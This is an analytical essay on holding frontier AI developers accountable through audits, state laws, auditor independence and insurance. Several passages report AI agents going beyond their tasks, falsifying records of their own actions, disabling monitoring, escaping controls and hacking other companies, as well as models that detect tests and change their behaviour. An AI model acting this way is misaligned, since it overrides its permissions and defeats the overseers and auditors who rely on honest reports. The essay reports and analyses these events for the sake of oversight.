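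Competition led to another promise. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November, the day California sued. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to set it up. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord on AI and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A company can evidently be pushed to match a rival's promise in public, but it's much harder for the rival to check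 whether the company keeps it.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). People who press AI companies often ask them to give up launches over safety, as OpenAI did here.

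Most of the direct evidence points to OpenAI's own standards. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, named two tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, they measured whether the model stayed within the work it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions honestly. This reason is specific, and OpenAI had little motive to invent it because it makes the company's technology look bad. The main weakness is that the evidence comes only from OpenAI, since no outside group published the test results.

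None of these reports shows that regulators or critics caused the decision, but the timing makes some influence likely. The two failures resemble what the agents did in July, when they went beyond their tasks and experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. OpenAI had announced stricter requirements after the break-in, and Bonta's office was already investigating. If GPT-6.1 Astra had later broken into another company, prosecutors would have started by asking for its failed test results. OpenAI's managers could have foreseen that without any regulator or critic contacting them.

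Commercial caution could also explain the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike a flaw in an internal test, a model that exceeds its permissions would annoy paying customers, because it might change files they had told it to leave alone. OpenAI also had other products to sell in the meantime. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, although the new model promised a major improvement at working without help. The delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

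Jain's tests probably stopped the release, and the events of July had probably made OpenAI take such tests more seriously. In April 2025 the company launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts. By September 2026 it had a specific test and acted on the result. Only people inside OpenAI could say how much of that change came from lawsuits, from fright at its own agents and from experience.

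### Depending on insiders

Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke company rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

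OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules. Both accounts could be partly true. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about what employees send outside the company, and an employee could break those rules while trying to tell an evaluator something important.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they say. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Such caution would hinder an investigation of OpenAI more than one of a car company, because anyone can buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, while METR's investigators depended on OpenAI's staff to explain the data and find more of it. An employee who fears being fired for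 a frank answer will say less, and the investigator may never learn that there was more to ask about.

Journalists depend on the same people. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

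This anonymous report is limited evidence, because it says "many" without giving a number and because worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. But OpenAI's own account of July had already described one internal model that escaped its controls, which makes the employees' fears easier to believe. Ratings of ChatGPT or Claude could not have detected the risks they feared, since watchdogs can test only the models they have access to.

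### Grades for companies and a statement against one

Watchdogs can still judge a developer by its policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, does this in its *AI Safety Index*. Its staff collect public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts uses this evidence to grade each company from A to F. The December 2025 edition covered eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, such as how they assess risks, what they disclose and whether they have a plan for controlling AI more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI each got C+, Google DeepMind got C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No developer scored above a D on controlling highly capable AI.

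OpenAI had climbed from D+ in the first edition a year earlier. That may reflect real improvement, but the institute changed its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions, and OpenAI was publishing more about its safety work for several other reasons. Convincing evidence that the grades influence companies would be a company adopting a policy soon after losing marks for lacking it, and saying that was why. In explaining its changes in August 2026, OpenAI credited the break-in and the power of its next model, and did not mention a grade.

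The index's grades are also based mostly on what companies write down, whereas crash-test engineers test the car itself. Before July 2026, OpenAI used monitoring software on most of its internal coding agents. A reviewer reading OpenAI's policies would rightly have given it credit for that, but could not have known that the software was off during some of the company's most dangerous tests.

Even a company with a good grade may not keep its policies. Anthropic had the highest score in the December 2025 edition, and two months later it dropped its pledge on safeguards.

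A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, on 18 November 2026 criticised Anthropic partly for that decision. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning everyone else against it. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, a co-founder and leader of the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although the institute had ranked Anthropic first. The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic's top-ranked grade was only a C+.

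The organisers chose a company with much to lose from such a charge, whereas xAI would probably have ignored it. Anthropic's reputation for caution had helped it win customers during the Pentagon dispute. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, and investors might worry about damage to a reputation that helps sales.

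Anthropic argues, as it did when it dropped the pledge, that one company can't usefully stop while its competitors carry on. The signatories could accept that competition is real and reply that a company under that pressure may still be moving faster than it has to. But they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so no single change by Anthropic could have satisfied them all. By early December the statement had not led to a visible change in Anthropic's practices, though less than three weeks had passed.

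### When scrutiny teaches companies to keep quiet

California got some of its evidence from what OpenAI had openly published. Bonta's complaint uses the company's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such information.

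Suppose a company has an accident that no outsider has noticed. Admitting it would cost $20 million in fines and lost business. Hiding it would cost nothing if nobody found out and $50 million if somebody did. A company that cares only about money will hide the accident unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40% (20 divided by 50). If the penalty for concealment rose to $200 million, the company would admit the accident at any chance above 10%. Punishing every accident more severely, whether or not the company reported it, wouldn't have that effect.

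The attack on Hugging Face was likely to be traced, because the company had already gone public and had outside specialists looking for the culprit. An accident that stays inside a developer's own network leaves no outside victim to report it. OpenAI did disclose that its agents had attacked its own systems, so companies don't always base disclosure on the chance of being caught. Still, METR's report acknowledges that its investigators considered whether harsh findings would discourage developers from inviting anyone in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents would remove their choice about whether to disclose, provided that somebody can detect the incidents they leave out.

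Pressure can also lead a company to keep a model for itself. Watchdogs, customers and parents can exert much of their pressure only once a product is on sale. If this pressure makes releasing a model expensive enough, a developer may give it only to its own researchers, who can use it to write software and build the next model. Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to do this with future models.

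Not releasing a model protects people from some dangers, because criminals can't rent it and lonely teenagers can't talk to it. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the July attack on Hugging Face supports that. The model that did most to drive the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. A rule that only stopped companies from selling unsafe models would not have prevented the attack.

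## Outside auditors: can those who check AI companies stay independent?

Anyone can test ChatGPT, but outsiders need OpenAI's permission to examine a prototype it does not plan to sell. METR spent six days at the company after the Hugging Face break-in, on terms OpenAI could have refused. An auditor with regular access would not have to wait for an accident or for the company to invite it in.

Without an outside auditor, even serious accidents can go unnoticed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe what Anthropic found when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Months earlier, a contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online, and Anthropic's models had then broken into three other companies without anyone noticing at the time. The models took data from one company and left malicious software at another.

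### What the laws and the White House accord require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that build the most capable models, but only Illinois requires them to hire an auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) promised to hire auditors voluntarily when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The starting dates for the state laws below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

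| Instrument | Main duties | In force | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an anonymous channel for employees' concerns | From the start of 2027 | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
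| White House accord | Set up internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee | Voluntary | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

California and New York ask large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which is different from requiring an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois's strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (Cooley, 2026). Each year, an auditor must check whether these developers have obeyed the law and whether their internal controls for obeying it work (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

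Much of the Illinois auditor's job is to check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer that promises little may have an easier audit. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a supporter of stricter checks, contrasts auditing whether a laboratory "lived up to its word" with crash-testing its products. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but AI auditors are only beginning to write theirs, so the first AI auditors will have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

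The White House accord covers more of a company's work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories should monitor what their models can do and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check these controls, and both would report to an independent board committee. In early December the companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

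The accord sets no date for the audit itself, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone had examined a model. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a deception lawsuit like those against OpenAI. Suing a company for hiring a weak auditor would be much harder, because the accord doesn't say who is qualified or what counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them. The warning is sound, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

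### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such an audit could work. Miles Brundage, who worked with Askell and Hadfield on the 2019 paper about safety and competition, now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. Several contributors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they may gain if audits become common.

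The auditor first decides which risks to cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to consider criminals misusing a model, the model misbehaving by itself, thieves stealing the model or its users' data, and social harms such as addiction. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its employees use. The auditor then takes a claim, such as "we monitor every agent during testing", and looks for evidence in records, interviews and its own experiments. Some experiments remove the model's safeguards to find out how much damage it could do if they failed.

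The auditor also compares the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The company may correct factual errors in the draft report but may not change the conclusions. The public gets a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator get the full report. The report's conclusions expire when the facts behind them change, for example when the company replaces the model.

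How much anyone can conclude depends on how much the auditor was able to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with very rough estimates of cost:

| Assurance | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model's answers, some internal documents, a few interviews | Glaring failures, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
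| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents, staff from many departments | Carelessness, and results the company picked to look good | Problems outside the samples; models the company doesn't mention |
| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, and any process or decision | Most concealment | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
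| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also computer hardware, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026, only limited audits were practical. Brundage and colleagues recommended limited audits as a minimum for frontier developers and moderate audits as the next goal for the leading developers.

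A limited audit would almost certainly have missed the danger that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the auditor would have tested a model and mostly taken OpenAI's word about how it monitored its other work. A moderate audit might have found that the monitoring was off, but only if the auditor looked at the right tests. If a developer ran 200 groups of tests and left the monitoring off in five, an auditor who checked 20 groups at random would have a 59% chance of missing all five. An audit at the high level, with every test open to inspection, would probably have found the problem.

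A model's behaviour during an audit may also mislead the auditor. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) reports that the most capable models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour, much as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. In a moderate audit, the auditor examines the model's internal workings for signs of this and checks that customers get the same model the auditor tested.

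### What went wrong with credit ratings

This access is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead.

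By the 2000s, banks were bundling thousands of home loans into securities and choosing which agencies would rate them. The top rating, triple-A, let a bank sell the securities to pension funds and other investors that had to hold safe assets. A small group of banks arranged most of the deals, and an agency that refused to give a triple-A could lose a bank's next deal to a competitor.

According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of them later lost that rating. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million.

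Honest mistakes were partly to blame, since the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. Clearer evidence of the conflict of interest comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging borrowers before S&P did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied 797 corporate bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it still charged investors, but the difference disappeared after S&P switched in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or that came from weaker borrowers.

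A company that can choose its auditor may get a lenient result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors would mistakenly pass an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company with an unsafe model would pass 10% of the time if it had to accept the first verdict, but 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³) if it could consult all three and publish the best result.

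Illinois deals with only part of this problem. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says the developer hires the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the developer. An unfavorable audit therefore can't reduce the auditor's fee this year, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. An auditor with three clients that each pay $1 million would lose a third of its income if one of them left over an unfavorable audit.

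AI auditors might also get away with leniency for longer than the rating agencies did. Homeowners defaulted on their loans within a few years, which exposed the bad ratings. An auditor who approved weak safeguards against a rare disaster could retire before one happened.

### Licences, lotteries and a common fund

Hadfield proposes *regulatory markets*, in which the government decides how safe AI must be and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet that standard. Developers must pay one of these organisations, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that does its job badly. Fathom, a nonprofit led by Hadfield's co-author Andrew Freedman, campaigns for the idea. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that this system keeps developers, testers and standard-setters separate.

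Legislators know less about AI than developers do, and their rules can quickly go out of date. Specialists competing for work could improve their tests much faster than legislators could update their rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who would report to federal overseers. It has not become law. In late September, Duball said that Congress was deadlocked over AI and that Trump opposed federal legislation.

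The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers might then compete by being lenient instead of inventing better tests. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the government repeats some of the verifiers' work, which would require experts of its own. A shortage of those experts is a main reason for using private verifiers.

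Some versions also offer developers legal protection in return for a certificate. A Californian bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from certain lawsuits, but it failed this year. Under such a law, if a verifier mistakenly certified a dangerous product, the people it harmed might be unable to sue the developer. Connecticut has chosen a milder version, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

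Another remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a test of this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

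This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers measured the harm as well as the reports. But they changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much the lottery achieved alone. Remeasuring smoke is also easier than reassessing a developer's safeguards. And few organisations can assess a frontier model, so a lottery might pick one without the right skills. A government official could choose more carefully, but might send a hostile auditor to a company that had displeased the president. Anthropic would have reason to worry about that, because the government threatened to label it a supply-chain risk.

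Assigning auditors to AI companies, instead of letting the companies choose them, is probably easier to introduce before auditors have regular clients they want to keep. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would choose which credit rating agency rated certain new securities. The final law required only a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan.

A common fund would help even if companies kept some say over who audits them, because no auditor would be paid directly by the company it was judging. A levy of $5 million a year on each of the accord's six signatories would raise $30 million, roughly enough for high-assurance audits of all six. Brundage and colleagues say such audits must not depend on payment from the company being audited. A levy fixed by law would be safer than an annual grant, which politicians could cut after an unwelcome report.

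### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An auditor that wrongly approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation, but an insurer that makes the same mistake has to pay the claims.

Insurance could help when a company is too small to pay for the harm it causes. The company in the earlier example was worth $500 million and would not spend $50 million to cut its yearly chance of causing $2 billion of harm from 5% to 1%. If the law made it insure the full $2 billion, and the insurer charged exactly the average loss, the premium would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $20 million with it. The company would then spend the $50 million to save $80 million in premiums.

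That result depends on courts making the insurer pay for all the harm. If victims win only one case in three, the precaution lowers the premium by less than it costs, so the company won't pay for it.

The insurer also has to know whether the company took the precaution. If it can't tell, it must charge the same premium either way, and the company has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance makes people safer only when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can make customers pay part of each claim, set premiums according to risk, monitor customers or refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. Some insurers have spread good practice in this way, while others have sold cover too cheaply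 to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it did not fund the research.

Insurers now know too little about AI to do this well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use, what the customers use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things. Compulsory insurance would therefore also need auditors. But if the insurer hired them, they would work for a client that loses money when they miss a danger. Car insurers have a similar incentive, and they pay for honest crash tests.

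Trout also describes a problem caused by AI companies' shared reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged public trust in nuclear power generally, and a disaster at one AI company could hurt all of them. Suppose such a disaster would cost each of six companies $100 billion. If one company could lower the yearly chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, that would be worth $600 million to the industry but only $100 million to that company. If the precaution costs $300 million, a selfish company will skip it and hope that the others are more careful.

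An insurer that covered the whole industry would have more reason to insist on the precaution. In a blog post, the Institute for Law and AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant isn't rewarded for also protecting the neighbours, whereas a company that insures the whole neighbourhood saves money on every house. Trout favours a single specialised insurer for the major AI developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their disasters. But the members might be tempted to make cover expensive for a new competitor.

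Catastrophes are hard to insure under any arrangement. A car insurer can predict next year's claims from millions of past crashes, and one driver's crash rarely causes another's. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims on the same day. Dean Ball imagined a $5 trillion cyberattack, and Baker gave it a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A fair premium would be $500 million a year, so the insurer would need 10,000 years of premiums to pay one claim. A law would have to limit the cover, as American law does for nuclear accidents, and beyond that limit neither the insurer nor a bankrupt developer would pay.

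Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked governments for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and agents, which are much smaller risks. Trout accepts that suitable insurance will not develop by itself and proposes that the law require it, but only for catastrophic risks. Companies could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because no outsider's money would be at risk.

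Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people outside the product's market, because customers give developers little reason to prevent them. Insurers would also find these risks the hardest to price. But an insurer can require a developer to monitor every dangerous test without knowing the exact price of the risk, and that requirement might prevent more harm than an accurate premium would.

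### Certificates as a signal to buyers

An auditor's approval might also help a careful company sell its products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, whose paper comes from a group that promotes certification, compare AI with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. They argue that companies' own disclosures don't solve the problem, because nobody outside has verified them. Investors have trouble judging too. In a survey the paper cites, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought responsible AI companies were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

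A certificate helps buyers only if careless companies find it harder to get. Suppose it brings in $20 million of extra profit and the audit costs $1 million. A careful developer gains $19 million by getting one. A careless developer would first have to spend $50 million on safeguards, so it won't get one. But if a lenient auditor will pass it without those safeguards, the careless developer will buy a certificate too, and buyers will be no better informed.

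In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage said large businesses might demand audits before buying AI. They have the bargaining power to do so, but they would care less about a certificate covering attacks on strangers than about one covering risks to themselves. Governments have more reason to care about attacks on strangers, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of the AI they buy.

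Buyers could also misunderstand what a certificate covers. A company might advertise itself as "audited" after a three-week test of one model, and few customers would ask about the rest of its work. Stating the level of assurance on the certificate would help, just as a car's crash rating identifies the test used.

### Cost, secrecy and an advantage for large companies

Audit fees are a small expense for the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with revenue of $500 million, the Illinois threshold, 0.2% of its revenue. A $300,000 audit would cost a start-up with revenue of $5 million 6%. Illinois exempts small developers, but some of them may build dangerous models, and people who want fewer safeguards could switch to their products.

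Large companies may benefit even more from helping to write the rules. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and smaller competitors did not sign it. In August, leading AI companies and the White House also agreed on a separate voluntary framework for government review of models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the framework secret and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Laboratories that haven't seen the rules can't prepare for a review.

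Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of a developer's security would help anyone trying to steal its models. But someone besides the developer and its auditor should be able to read the whole report, to check that the redactions protect legitimate secrets and don't hide failures. Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy, according to DLA Piper (2026), although the developer must keep one while it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The auditor in the Meta settlement can at least report concerns directly to the states.

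Employees might know, but the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them more cautious about speaking to outsiders. Illinois requires large developers to let staff report concerns anonymously and to give those who do monthly updates on the company's response. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
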